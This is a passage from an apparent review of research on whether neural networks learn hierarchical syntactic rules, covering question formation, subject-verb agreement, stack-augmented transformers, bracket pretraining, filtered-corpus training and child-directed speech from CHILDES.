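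McCoy and colleagues accept that a child would need some way of finding the right trees. They suggest that children might first work out basic phrase structure from intonation or meaning and only then learn to form questions, in which case they would not need inborn knowledge of trees.

### Brackets in larger language models

The bracket result comes from one small recurrent design, and brackets have worked much better in transformers trained on ordinary text. A syntactic language model predicts each sentence together with the brackets of its syntax tree. *A Systematic Study of Compositional Syntactic Transformer Language Models* (Zhao, Xve and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 versions that also compute a vector for each phrase when its closing bracket appears. On a benchmark covering six kinds of syntactic phenomena, an ordinary transformer scored 64.1, a transformer that treated the brackets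 as extra words scored 73.1, and the best version with phrase vectors scored 82.4.

Computing along the tree therefore still helped, but not in every version. Four of the 16 scored between 41 and 52, below the ordinary transformer. All four used a small separate module to combine phrases with any number of parts, and Zhao and colleagues think the module was too weak for that job.

The correct trees matter here too. In *Transformer Grammars*, Sartran, Barrett and colleagues (2022) replaced real parses with uniformly left- or right-branching trees. This reduced the performance of a transformer that had the trees only as text, and it caused a larger drop in one whose attention followed the tree.

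Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models*, found less reason to change the architecture. They used the same syntactic benchmark and BLiMP, a large set of English minimal pairs. These are the results for models with 100 million parameters:

| Training text and attention | Syntactic benchmark | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text, ordinary attention | 69.8 | 70.8 |
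| Text with brackets, ordinary attention | 81.4 | 81.0 |
| Text with brackets, attention restricted by the tree | 79.2 | 83.3 |
| Text with shuffled brackets, ordinary attention | 76.6 | 67.8 |

Adding brackets to the text helped about as much as a tree-shaped computation. Some of the gain on the first benchmark may have come from the extra positions to compute with, since even shuffled brackets raised that score, but brackets helped on BLiMP only when they were in the right places. In a model with a billion parameters, trained on about 100 billion words and word pieces, brackets beat plain text by only about two points on each benchmark. Wang and colleagues did not test restricted attention at that size.

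These results do not overturn McCoy's, because the models learned from ordinary text rather than ambiguous data. The models also still depend on a parser to supply the trees.

### Stacks without parse trees

DuSell and Cotterell looked for an architecture that would favour the hierarchical rule without receiving any trees. They added a stack, a memory in which the last item stored is the first to come out. This suits nested clauses because a network could store "walrus", put the relative clause on top of it, and remove the clause when it ends, leaving "walrus" on top when "does" arrives.

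An ordinary stack either adds an item or removes one, and training by small adjustments needs something more gradual. A differentiable stack performs every action at once, each to some degree. In the simpler of the two types they used, the superposition stack, the network assigns probabilities to pushing a new vector, doing nothing and popping the top one. The new stack is the weighted average of the three results:

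$$V_t = a_{\text{push}} V_{\text{push}} + a_{\text{none}} V_{t-1} + a_{\text{pop}} V_{\text{pop}}$$

For example, if the network gives probabilities of 0.8 to pushing, 0.1 to leaving the stack unchanged and 0.1 to popping, the top of the stack becomes 80% the new vector, 10% the old top and 10% the vector beneath it. The network then reads the top. It learns when to push and pop from the ordinary training loss, without direct supervision of these actions.

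The other type, the nondeterministic stack, simulates a machine with a stack and a few internal states. It tracks all possible sequences of actions together. At the same word, one sequence can push while another pops, depending on each sequence's state and the top of its stack. The nondeterministic stack can therefore keep several analyses of an unfinished sentence open.

DuSell and Cotterell combined both types of stack with simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and transformers, all with about 200,000 parameters. In the recurrent networks, the hidden state controls the stack, and the stack's output becomes part of the next input. In the five-layer transformers, the stack replaces ordinary attention in one or two layers. DuSell and Cotterell tried two because one could analyse the statement and the other could handle the structure of the question.

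The recurrent networks mostly failed the ordinary tests even with a stack. DuSell and Cotterell blame the fixed size of the hidden state, which makes it hard to copy a whole sentence accurately. The transformers passed all the ordinary tests. The table shows the probability they assigned to the hierarchical rule's answer, averaged over five runs.

| Transformer | English questions, first word | English questions, complete | German questions, first word | English tense with "do" | English passives, second word |
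|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stack | 65% | 0.5% | 87% | 15% | 53% |
| One superposition stack | 33% | 4% | 99.9% | 37% | 57% |
| Two superposition stacks | 70% | 16% | 99.6% | 13% | 76% |
| One nondeterministic stack | 73% | 32% | 100% | 48% | 61% |
| Two nondeterministic stacks | 86% | 19% | 98% | 17% | 57% |

The clearest gain is on complete English questions. One nondeterministic stack raised the probability of the correct question from 0.5% to 32% and lowered the probability of the question produced by the linear rule from 11% to 2%. The probability of the correct question varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points around the 32%.

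The other results are weaker. Results on passives varied so much between runs that the averages hardly distinguish the designs. In German, no transformer gave the complete correct question an average probability above 0.4%.

The tense task is the main problem for the idea that stacks supply a hierarchical bias. The figures in the table come from an easier version in which every verb uses "do" or "does", and even there the best network slightly favoured agreement with the nearest noun. On McCoy's original tense task, the transformer with one nondeterministic stack chose the hierarchical answer 6% of the time, against 9% for the transformer without a stack. No stack network therefore favours the hierarchical rule on both questions and tense, as a general bias would require. The scores also do not show whether the networks use their stacks to keep track of clauses.

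### Trees that networks induce

Some language models produce an explicit tree for each sentence as they process it, so researchers can inspect the structure the model has learned. *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models* (Arps, Sajjad and Kallmeyer, 2025) compares three such designs, none of which is given correct trees in training. StructFormer and UDGN estimate which words depend on which others and use these links to guide attention. GPST groups words into phrases and builds a vector for each phrase, much like McCoy's encoder, but it must infer the grouping.

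The researchers trained each design three times on the same 100 million words and word pieces of English, changing only the random seed. The trees differed substantially between runs of the same design. For example, GPST's overlap with a uniformly left-branching tree was 16%, 30% and 40% in its three runs. The trees changed little after the first tenth of the longest training runs, so stopping training too early does not alone explain the differences.

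The trees were mostly nontrivial but not especially accurate. Only 14% to 26% of StructFormer's links agreed with those of a conventional parser. GPST did better, with about 44% of its phrases matching the parser's in one run, after the parser's trees were converted to the same two-branch format. Trees of this quality may not be enough to give a model a hierarchical preference, since McCoy's tree-based network lost its preference when the trees were wrong. However, Arps and colleagues did not test their models on ambiguous data.

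On BLiMP, an ordinary transformer averaged 76.3%, ahead of StructFormer at 73.5%, GPST at 72.4% and UDGN at 69.8%. GPST did slightly better than the ordinary transformer on subject-verb agreement (87.6% against 85.6%), but took nearly three times as long to train for the same number of steps.

GPST's advantage was clearer on artificial strings of nested brackets, where the correct structure is known. Arps and colleagues tested whether the models could tell a correct string from one with misplaced brackets, using strings up to twice as long as those in training. GPST was the most accurate and lost the least accuracy when the misplaced brackets were far apart. Its trees were also the most consistent between runs on these bracket languages. English is harder, partly because many of its sentences allow more than one analysis.

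### Training on brackets first

A network's starting weights are another place to put a bias. Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, left the transformer unchanged but trained it briefly on an artificial language before moving to ordinary web text. They compared four languages:

| Language | Example | Structure |
|---|---|---|
| One type of bracket | `((()))` | nested |
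| Several types of bracket | `([{}])` | nested |
| Several types, crossing allowed | `([{])}` | each type nested, but types can cross |
| Copying | `123123` | a string repeated, with no nesting |

The language with crossing brackets worked best. Without bracket training, a model with a billion parameters reached a certain loss after 1.63 billion words and word pieces of web text. When it first trained on about 30 million bracket symbols, it reached the same loss after 1.10 billion in total, a saving of 33%. Each bracket symbol replaced about 17 words or word pieces of ordinary text. Beyond a certain point, more bracket training slowed the learning of English.

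Extra training alone does not explain the saving. In smaller models with 160 million parameters, starting with random strings made the final loss worse, and starting with a separate sample of web text helped less than starting with either language with several types of bracket. Hu and colleagues also generated imitations of the best language that matched its frequencies of single symbols, pairs and triples but broke the rule that every bracket must close. These helped less than the language itself.

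The model still uses some of what it learned from brackets after it is trained on English. Hu and colleagues identified the half of the attention heads that mattered most after bracket training, trained the model on English, and then removed the other heads. The model predicted English better and scored higher on BLiMP with those heads than with a random half.

The benefit of bracket training may not come from nesting. The language that helped most allows brackets to cross, and Hu and colleagues think it beats the strictly nested language with several bracket types because transformers can learn its rule in a way that extends to longer strings. In the smaller models, even the copying language improved BLiMP accuracy, although it contains no nesting and did not lower the loss on English. The experiment does not show whether bracket training would change which rule a network learns from ambiguous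 examples.

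## Changing which sentences the training data contain

In McCoy's question task, the network is trained to copy centre-embedded sentences but never to turn them into questions. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis found in *Sometimes I am a Tree* that these copied sentences largely determine which rule a transformer learns.

They trained six-layer language models for 300,000 steps, as Ahuja's group had done, but with 50 seeds per condition instead of five. They kept the question examples the same and changed only the copied sentences.

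| Sentences to copy | Outcome over 50 seeds |
|---|---|
| None | no run learned the hierarchical rule |
| Right-branching only | no run learned the hierarchical rule |
| Centre-embedded only | most runs learned the hierarchical rule |

Every run scored 100% on the ordinary test, so even the networks that failed on the generalisation set had learned the task, but not all of them had learned the linear rule. In a follow-up with 50,000 questions and 50,000 copied sentences, Qin and colleagues varied the mix more finely. When none of the copied sentences were centre-embedded, accuracy on the generalisation set was about 25%, which they treat as random guessing among the language's four auxiliaries ("do", "don't", "does" and "doesn't"). When 1% of the copied sentences (500) were centre-embedded, accuracy fell to 0%, which means that the networks moved the first auxiliary every time.

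Ahuja's group had also found worse generalisation after removing the copying examples, and thought the main reason was that the test sentences had become unfamiliar. The 25% score fits that explanation. But 500 examples were enough for the networks to apply the linear rule consistently to centre-embedded sentences. They learned the hierarchical rule only when these sentences made up a much larger share of the training data, so the sentences must do more than make the test sentences familiar.

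At the other end of the scale, adding just 1% of right-branching sentences to an otherwise centre-embedded copying set made the hierarchical rule much less likely, which is harder to explain. The 50,000 question examples contain no centre-embedded sentences in any condition, so the networks already had plenty of simpler sentences to learn from.

### Why word pairs are not enough

Qin and colleagues explain the effect of centre embedding by what a language model needs in order to predict the next word. Suppose that a model predicts each auxiliary only from the word directly before it:

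| Sentence | Auxiliary | Word before it | Its subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| the walrus does see the newts that the yaks do comfort | does | walrus | walrus |
| | do | yaks | yaks |
| the walrus that the yaks do comfort does read | do | yaks | yaks |
| | does | comfort | walrus |

In the right-branching sentence, the subject comes immediately before the verb both times, so counts of word pairs are enough to choose between "do" and "does". In the centre-embedded sentence, the word before "does" is "comfort", which has the same form whether the subject is singular or plural. A model that looks three words back finds "yaks" and wrongly predicts "do". It has to look six words back to find "walrus", and further if the relative clause is longer. A model that keeps track of clauses doesn't have this problem with length.

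Word pairs don't cover every right-branching sentence. In "the dogs that do wait", for example, "dogs" is two words before "do". A short, fixed window is enough for such sentences, but centre-embedded clauses vary in length, so no fixed window covers them all.

This argument is about which method would be efficient and doesn't show what the networks compute. It does fit Yedetore and Kim's experiment, in which most language models moved the first auxiliary once the plurals were removed from the training data, even though the centre-embedded sentences remained. Centre embedding probably helps because it separates subjects from the auxiliaries that agree with them.

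### Relative clauses in the tense task

In the tense task, the main examples can include centre-embedded sentences without showing whether the verb agrees with its subject or with the nearest noun, as long as the nouns have the same number. "The keys that unlock the cabinets are here" fits both rules. So does "The keys to the cabinets are here", which has a prepositional phrase instead of a relative clause. Qin and colleagues call sentences of this second type right-branching, although the phrase comes between the subject and its verb.

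They raised the share of training examples with relative clauses from 5% to 95%, keeping the total number of examples fixed and again using 50 seeds. At 5%, most runs scored below 50% on test sentences with prepositional phrases, which means they favoured the nearest noun, and around 50% on sentences with relative clauses. As the share rose to 50%, most runs succeeded on both. Training on more relative clauses therefore also changed how the networks treated prepositional phrases.

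The type of relative clause also had some effect. Clauses like "that unlock the cabinets", in which the keys do the unlocking, led to higher tense scores than clauses like "that the bear uses". Both types worked equally well for questions.

As in McCoy's tense data, agreement with the first noun would also succeed on both test sets. The question results don't have this problem.

### Runs that settle and runs that don't

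On McCoy's original question data, which mix both types of copied sentence, Qin's networks all reached 0% on the generalisation set once the training loss had levelled off. Many then began to improve, but not steadily. Some swung between high and low scores for the rest of training, while their accuracy on the ordinary test stayed constant. To measure this, Qin and colleagues recorded the generalisation score every 2,000 steps and averaged the size of the changes, a quantity called total variation:

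$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} \left| \mathrm{Acc}_t - \mathrm{Acc}_{t-1} \right|$$

Here $\mathrm{Acc}_t$ is the score at checkpoint $t$ and $|T|$ is the number of checkpoints. A run whose score rises smoothly from 0% to 100% over 150 checkpoints has a total variation of about 0.007. A run whose score changes by 20 points at every checkpoint has one of 0.2, even if it ends where it began.

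Across five mixes of copied sentences, every stable run ended near 0% or near 100%. When one type of sentence dominated, most runs settled on the corresponding rule. With 10% right-branching sentences, more runs kept oscillating, and some of the stable runs followed the linear rule while others followed the hierarchical rule.

The link between stability and extreme scores may be partly arithmetic, since a network's score cannot fluctuate while it applies one rule to every sentence. But a network could also have a stable score of 50% by always applying one rule to some sentences and the other rule to the rest, and none of these runs did.

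The 75% average of Ahuja's language models on English questions could therefore come from three runs at 100% and one at 0%, or from runs that stopped at different points while their accuracy was swinging. Qin and colleagues suggest that structural grokking comes from competition between the two types of sentence, which would allow a model to change rules late in training. This would complement the finding by Ahuja's group that linear and hierarchical subnetworks coexist within a network for most of training.

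### The number of distinct syntax trees

All the copied sentences could be centre-embedded and still have only one shape. "My unicorn loves her rabbit" and "Your zebra eats some apples" have no words in common but the same syntax tree. Qin's group varied the number of distinct trees among 50,000 centre-embedded copied sentences, and again trained 50 runs for each setting:

| Distinct trees | Training | What the networks learned |
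|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | stable | no general rule |
| About 5 to 20 | unstable | varied between runs |
| 50 or more | stable | the hierarchical rule |

The networks were not memorising sentences, although Qin and colleagues describe the top row as memorisation. When all the copied sentences had the same tree, the networks correctly formed questions from new sentences with that tree, despite having only copied such sentences in training. They also did well on similar trees, but accuracy fell as the trees became less similar, to 25% for the most distant. With five trees in the copying data, accuracy no longer depended on similarity.

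A varied set of trees does not by itself favour the hierarchical rule. The researchers repeated the experiment with 99% right-branching sentences and varied the trees of the remaining 1%. They found the same three stages, but this time the networks with the most varied data settled on the linear rule. The variety of trees affected whether the networks learned a general rule, and the share of centre-embedded sentences affected which one.

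### Evidence from a second task

In these experiments, the useful evidence comes from copying the same kinds of sentence that are used in question formation. A child also learns other constructions, such as passives and tenses, and evidence that one of them depends on structure might carry over to the others. McCoy and colleagues tested this in 2020 by training a GRU without attention both to form questions and to change verb tense. They added examples that distinguished the hierarchical rule from the linear one to one task, left the other task's examples consistent with both rules, and measured generalisation on that second task. They used 100 random seeds per condition.

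| Training | Ambiguous questions | Ambiguous tense |
|---|---|---|
| One task | 1% | 4% |
| Both tasks | 9% | 17% |
| Both tasks, auxiliaries in the tense sentences too | 1% | 99% |

Training data that showed the hierarchical rule in one task barely affected generalisation on the other. McCoy's group suspected that the two tasks' sentences were too different, since the question data use "does giggle" where the tense data use "giggles". When they added auxiliaries to the tense sentences, the tense score jumped to 99%.

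They call this success likely spurious. The question data include examples in which the network copies "my zebras by the yak do read". In the modified tense task, the network has to turn "my zebras by the yak did read" into that same sentence, so it could have learned the right output from copying rather than from forming questions. The tense data contain no questions that could help with question formation in the same way, and the question score stayed at 1%.

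In *Structure Here, Bias There*, Mulligan, Frank and Linzen (2021) trained GRUs with attention on pairs of tasks drawn from questions, tense and passives, all with auxiliaries. One task in each pair was ambiguous between the hierarchical and linear rules, while the side task included examples that distinguished them. These examples followed the hierarchical rule in one version and the linear rule in another, which served as a control. If evidence of hierarchy transfers, the hierarchical version should help the ambiguous task more. The table gives the change in accuracy on complete sentences, in percentage points, compared with training on the ambiguous task alone. The last column is calculated from the two differences reported in the paper.

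| Ambiguous task | Side task | Side task hierarchical | Side task linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | passives | +31 | −4 |
| Passives | questions | +10 | −7 |
| Tense | passives | +16 | +10 |
| Tense | questions | +4 | 0 |
| Questions | tense | +14 | about +14 |

The clearest transfer is from passives to questions. Training on tense helped with questions just as much when the tense examples followed the linear rule, so that gain can't come from learning that tense depends on structure. Mulligan and colleagues think the extra sentences themselves contain cues to hierarchy, whether the examples that distinguish the two rules follow the linear or the hierarchical one.

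Mulligan's group explain the differences between pairs by the operations the tasks share. Forming a passive involves moving one phrase, deleting another and making the verb agree. Forming a question involves only movement, and changing tense involves only agreement. Passives therefore share an operation with each of the other tasks, which share none with each other. The group also mention a simpler possibility, that the passive data contained a larger share of examples that decide between the linear and hierarchical rules. No combination of tasks made the networks follow the hierarchical rule consistently.

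The small gain on tense from training on questions is puzzling given McCoy's 99%, because Mulligan's question data also included copied sentences in which the auxiliary agreed with its subject across another noun. A possible explanation is that Mulligan's networks, unlike McCoy's, had attention, which may make it easier to copy an auxiliary straight from the input without working out its number. Neither study tests this.

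### How many deciding examples a network needs

McCoy had shown in a control that models learn the hierarchical rule when the main task includes examples that fit only that rule, but not how many such examples are needed. Mulligan and colleagues added between 5 and 1,000 of them to the ambiguous main task. With one side task, the training set had about 200,000 examples. The scores below cover only the decisive words, such as the first word of a question, and are averaged over all side tasks.

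| Deciding examples | Passives | Questions | Tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 36% | 8% |
| 10 | 75% | 55% | 10% |
| 100 | 85% | 76% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 91% | 74% |

For questions, even five examples that distinguish the hierarchical rule from the linear one raised the score from 36% to 47%. Tense needed far more examples. The advantage of a hierarchical side task shrank as the number of these examples grew, and had largely disappeared by 1,000. Indirect evidence thus mattered most when there was almost no direct evidence, which is the situation assumed in poverty-of-the-stimulus arguments.

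### Captions with and without pictures

Kuribayashi and Baldwin (2023), in *Does Vision Accelerate Hierarchical Generalization in Neural Language Learners?*, moved this experiment to natural sentences. They took about 349,000 image captions in which the subject and the noun nearest the verb are both singular or both plural, as in "girl aged stands with a hand on a tree alone". They added captions that distinguish the two agreement rules, so that these made up 0%, 0.1%, 0.5% or 1% of the data. The networks were transformers that produce a caption word by word while attending to the image. For comparison, they trained the same networks with random noise in place of each image.

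Images could help a learner identify the subject of a sentence. A picture for "a cat with glasses walks" shows that the cat is walking and the glasses are not, so a learner that can match words to parts of the picture can tell that "cat" is the subject.

When few or none of the training captions distinguished the linear rule from the hierarchical rule, the networks scored below chance early in training. In every test caption, the subject and the nearest noun differ in number, so a score below chance means that the networks favoured the linear rule. When at least 0.5% of the training captions distinguished the rules, the networks gradually moved to the hierarchical rule. The images made almost no difference. With 1% of such captions, the main network scored 82 after 10,000 steps with images and 83 without. Guessing would score 50.

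The result was different for artificial captions such as "two red rectangles with a black circle play soccer", paired with drawings that contain only the objects mentioned. At 1%, after 100 training steps, the main network scored 91 with images and 33 without. By step 500 both versions were close to 100, so the images made the network change rules sooner but didn't affect the final result. But the subject is always the first noun in these captions, so the networks may have learned to make the verb agree with the first noun instead of the subject.

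Most of the ten image encoders that Kuribayashi and Baldwin tried gave a similar pattern, though two made the later scores on artificial captions much worse. Kuribayashi and Baldwin suggest that real images are too hard to match with the words. For example, one photograph shows a single boy, but its caption has a plural subject: "boys with eyes like that drive me crazy". Yedetore and Kim's formulas, which had helped their networks, never conflicted with the sentences in this way.

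### Removing one construction from ordinary text

A related method removes a construction from a large corpus and tests whether a model trained on the rest still accepts it. *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models Can Generalize* (Patil, Jumelet and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to LSTMs and transformers. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) gives the example of training a model on text in which no subject has a prepositional phrase, then testing it on subjects that do. The transformers were better at predicting text, but both designs did equally well on the grammatical tests, and filtering usually had only a small effect on their judgements.

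This result is limited evidence about whether the models favour linear or hierarchical rules, because the researchers removed only one construction at a time. A corpus without "the keys to the cabinet are" can still contain "the keys that open the cabinet are", which also contradicts the rule that a verb agrees with the nearest noun. The result shows that the models can extend agreement from one construction to another, but not that they would learn agreement with the subject if nothing in the text favoured it.

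Misra and Mahowald (2024) studied which training sentences help models learn a rare English pattern of article, adjective, number and noun, as in "a lovely five days". They concluded that models learn it from less rare patterns. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, point out that this approach can only test candidate sources that researchers have already thought of. Their own study searches the whole training text.

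The search uses influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one sentence were missing from its training data:

$$\Delta_i \approx \frac{a^{\top} H^{-1} b_i}{N}$$

Here $\Delta_i$ estimates how much removing sentence $i$ from the training data would raise a loss that is high when the model fails to prefer the grammatical sentences in a set of minimal pairs. The vector $a$ describes how that loss changes with the model's weights, $b_i$ describes how the loss on sentence $i$ changes with them, $H$ describes the curvature of the training loss, and $N$ is the number of sentences. The estimate is large when learning to predict sentence $i$ also strengthens the preference for the grammatical sentences. Dai's group used a normalised approximation so that sentences with unusually large effects on the weights would not dominate the ranking.

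For each of Patil's 15 constructions, they ranked about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences, set aside those that contained the construction, and took the top 60,000 of the rest. They trained new models without those 60,000 sentences. In every case, accuracy fell further than when they removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency, with a median extra loss of 12 percentage points.

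These influential sentences often share part of the construction's structure. For example, one construction has a reflexive after a subject with a relative clause, as in "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves". An influential sentence for it was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has the subject and the reflexive but no relative clause. Shared vocabulary mattered much less, as removing sentences chosen for having words in common with the test pairs did less damage.

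The largest drops were mostly in constructions that the models had barely learned. Dai and colleagues note that for these, removing sentences may just shift preferences tied to the wording of the test templates. They did not check by hand how many direct examples their filters had missed. They also report that *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) found only weak generalisation, so models do not always make good use of indirect evidence.

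*Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences* (Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2026) used a broader filter, which split up every noun phrase with more than one of three types of modifier. The training text contained "two dogs" and "fluffy dogs" but never "two fluffy dogs". The models still preferred orders like "two fluffy dogs" to alternatives like "fluffy two dogs" in 70% to 76% of test items. The strength of each modifier's association with its noun predicted their choices only slightly better than chance. The preferred order reflects how the meanings are grouped, with "two" applying to "fluffy dogs" as a unit, so the models favoured a structured order without direct examples of it. It remains unknown what they learned this preference from.

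### Evidence from another language

If a network learns a general preference for hierarchy, it should keep that preference when the language changes. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested this by training small transformers first on Wikipedia text in English, German, Russian or Japanese, and then on English. They filtered the second-stage text to remove sentences with embedded clauses or with nouns between a subject and its verb. They filtered the first-stage text in the same way, but in some runs they then replaced half of the remaining sentences with ones that had both features. In the second stage, they froze the transformer layers so that only the word vectors could change.

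The table gives accuracy on an artificial set of English minimal pairs, averaged over three seeds. The gains, in percentage points, are the effect of including the richer sentences in the first stage.

| First language | Accuracy without them | Gain, vocabulary shared | Gain, 1,000 items shared | Gain, nothing shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 56.0% | +5.45 | +5.76 | +0.79 |
| German | 52.8% | +1.68 | +2.69 | +0.77 |
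| Russian | 51.1% | +1.04 | +1.64 | +0.14 |
| Japanese | 51.2% | +0.53 | +0.13 | −0.26 |

With the whole vocabulary shared, the statistical analysis supports a gain only for English and German. In the last column, the researchers gave every word of the second stage a new identity, so that even "the" was an unrelated symbol in the first and second English texts. The gain nearly vanished, although the grammar was the same. A preference for hierarchy that did not depend on particular words should have survived this change.

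The 1,000 words and word pieces shared between the languages make up about 60% of the running text when both languages are English, so the overlap is larger than Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest when they call it a minimal bridge. The frozen layers may also have made a completely new vocabulary unusually hard to learn, and the researchers leave open whether the effect would persist under more flexible training.

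With a shared vocabulary, English raised accuracy on a set of 130 natural sentences by 8.53 points, while German lowered it by 2.54 points. The set is too small to determine how the languages rank.

The baseline networks' accuracies of 51% to 56% could mean that they followed either no rule or the linear one, because agreement with the nearest noun can look like guessing on any test that mixes sentences with and without attractors. Yamaguchi's group do not report separate scores for the two kinds of sentence, but the make-up of the test allows a rough check. About 22% of the pairs test a verb inside a relative clause, as in "the farmer that the parents love", where the nearest noun is the subject. A network that always followed the nearest noun would get all of these right. If the other pairs combine singular and plural nouns evenly, as Marvin and Linzen's templates did, it would get half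 of them right, for a total of about 61%.

The baseline networks scored less than that, so they probably followed no consistent rule. But the best networks in the table, with English as the first language, reached only 61% to 62%. A network that had learned to apply the nearest-noun rule more reliably would score equally well, so the gain from English is not clear evidence of the hierarchical rule, even though Yamaguchi's group interpret it that way.

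The absence of a rule would also explain why these baselines differ from Kuribayashi and Baldwin's networks, which scored clearly below chance. Those networks were trained on ambiguous captions, many of which had a noun between subject and verb, always with the same number as the subject. Yamaguchi's filter removed all sentences with a noun in that position, so they appeared in the baseline networks' test but not in their training data. Similarly, Qin's networks that had no centre-embedded sentences to copy scored 25%.

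## Learners trained on the language children hear

Researchers who write the training sentences can control how much evidence they include for each rule, but children learn from whatever the people around them say. CHILDES, a database of transcribed conversations between children and adults, gives some idea of what children hear. It contains almost no questions that would rule out "move the first auxiliary".

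### What children hear and what they say

Legate and Yang (2002), in *Empirical re-assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, counted the deciding questions that adults asked two children, Nina and Adam. They were checking an estimate by Pullum and Scholz that such questions make up 0.1% to 1% of what children hear. Pullum and Scholz had based their estimate partly on the Wall Street Journal and one of Nina's 56 recorded sessions.

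| Child | Adult sentences | Questions | Deciding yes/no questions | Deciding questions with "where", "what" and so on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nina | 46,499 | 20,651 | 0 | 14 |
| Adam | 20,372 | 8,889 | 0 | 4 |

The 14 questions counted for Nina include "Where's the other dolly that was in here?" They make up 0.068% of the questions and 0.03% of all the sentences she heard. Even this count is generous, because nine of the 14 have no auxiliary in the relative clause, as in "Where's the little red duck that Nonna sent you?", so moving the first auxiliary would produce them too. *Teaching the unlearnable* (Ambridge, 2020) cites a search of about three million utterances addressed to children that found only one yes/no question that distinguishes the linear rule from the hierarchical one.

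Legate and Yang judged whether so few examples could be enough by looking at another choice that children settle at about the same age. English-speaking children stop leaving out subjects at around three, and the evidence that English requires a subject comes from sentences with an empty "there", as in "there is a dog". These sentences make up about 1.2% of what children hear, 40 times the share of the deciding questions Nina heard. Legate and Yang conclude that children do not learn the rule for questions from examples.

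Their comparison assumes that different rules take about the same number of examples to learn, but Mulligan's networks needed far more deciding examples for tense than for questions. The comparison also covers only direct evidence.

The best-known evidence that children follow the hierarchical rule comes from Crain and Nakayama (1987), in *Structure Dependence in Grammar Formation*. They gave children aged between three years two months and five years eleven months prompts such as "Ask Jabba if the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy". No child asked the question that the linear rule would produce, "Is the boy who watching Mickey Mouse is happy?"

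The children were often wrong in other ways. Yang and colleagues report accuracy of 38% for children younger than about four years seven months and 80% for the older group. A typical mistake was to put an auxiliary at the front without deleting one, as in "Is the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy?" This is consistent with a half-learned hierarchical rule, but because both auxiliaries are "is", we can't tell which one the child moved.

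Ambridge, Rowland and Pine (2008) later found, in *Is structure dependence an innate constraint?*, that children do make the linear error, but very rarely. Children of six and seven got only about 65% of these complex questions right. A model that behaved like a child would therefore make many mistakes, but hardly ever the one that the linear rule predicts.

### Counting pairs of words

If children rarely hear questions that distinguish a hierarchical rule from a linear one, perhaps they learn the right form from simpler regularities. An early sign of this came from Lewis and Elman's 2001 network. It was trained on artificial data that contained no questions with a relative clause on the subject, but it still predicted their correct form.

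In *Reappraising Poverty of Stimulus Argument*, an early version of a study published in 2005, Reali and Christiansen applied a simpler method to real speech. They counted the word pairs and word triples in about 10,000 sentences that nine mothers had said to children between 13 and 21 months old. None of these sentences was a deciding question. They used the counts to score 100 pairs of questions, such as "Is the lady who is there eating?" and the incorrect "Is the lady who there is eating?" Word-pair counts favoured the correct question 95% of the time, and word-triple counts 92%. The 2005 version reports 96% for word pairs.

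Kam, Stoyneshka and colleagues (2008), in *Bigrams and the Richness of the Stimulus*, repeated the experiment, got 87%, and then looked at which word pairs were responsible. The score of a question is the product of the probabilities of its word pairs, each estimated as

$$P(w_i \mid w_{i-1}) = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{c(w_{i-1}w_i)}{c(w_{i-1})} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{c(w_i)}{N}$$

where $c$ is a count in the training text and $N$ is the number of words in it. The second half keeps the probability above zero for pairs that never occurred. Take the questions "Is the little boy who is crying hurt?" and "Is the little boy who crying is hurt?" They share every word pair up to "boy who", so only the last three pairs of each can separate them. The figures are the estimated probabilities, multiplied by a constant to make them readable:

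| Question | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | who is: 134.84 | is crying: 0.04 | crying hurt: 0.03 |
| Incorrect | who crying: 0.04 | crying is: 7.18 | is hurt: 0.03 |

Both rows contain 0.04 and 0.03, which cancel out. The remaining values are 134.84 for "who is" and 7.18 for "crying is", so the correct question comes out about 19 times as probable. Of the six pairs in the table, only "who is" occurred in the training text.

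Every correct question in the test contained "who is" or "that is" in this position, and these two pairs accounted for 80 of the 87 successes. In the mothers' speech, "who is" came from questions like "Who is in there?" and "that is" from sentences like "That is a rose", never from relative clauses. The model succeeded because English happens to introduce relative clauses with the same words it uses for asking and pointing.

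Kam and colleagues confirmed this by giving the relative "who" and "that" their own labels. They then tried other kinds of question. "Undecided" means both versions received the same score.

| Test questions | Correct | Incorrect | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same type as Reali and Christiansen's | 87% | 13% | 0% |
| Same, with relative "who" and "that" relabelled | 18% | 36% | 46% |
| "Is the wagon your sister is pushing red?" | 35% | 15% | 50% |
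| "Does the boy who plays the drum want a cookie?" | 49% | 51% | 0% |
| Dutch questions that move the main verb | 32.5% | 55% | 12.5% |

The training text was very small, and more speech would supply more word pairs, but Kam had already found only modest gains from larger collections. The result shows that a model can choose the right question nearly every time for a reason unrelated to how questions work. It doesn't rule out learning from indirect evidence in general.

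### Neural networks trained on CHILDES

Neural networks can use much longer stretches of text than word pairs. In *How poor is the stimulus?*, Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer LSTMs and four-layer transformers on about 8.5 million words of adult speech from the North American part of CHILDES, with ten seeds for each. The networks predicted held-out speech better than a 5-gram model. They also did well on many of the constructions in Zorro, a set of minimal pairs with vocabulary suited to child-directed text.

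For questions, the researchers wanted to allow for more than two possible rules. From a statement such as "The dog who has seen a boy did try" they made six candidate questions and recorded which one each network found most probable:

| Auxiliary put at the front | Auxiliary deleted | Question |
|---|---|---|
| first | first | Has the dog who seen a boy did try? |
| first | main clause's | Has the dog who has seen a boy try? |
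| first | none | Has the dog who has seen a boy did try? |
| main clause's | first | Did the dog who seen a boy did try? |
| main clause's | main clause's | Did the dog who has seen a boy try? |
| main clause's | none | Did the dog who has seen a boy did try? |

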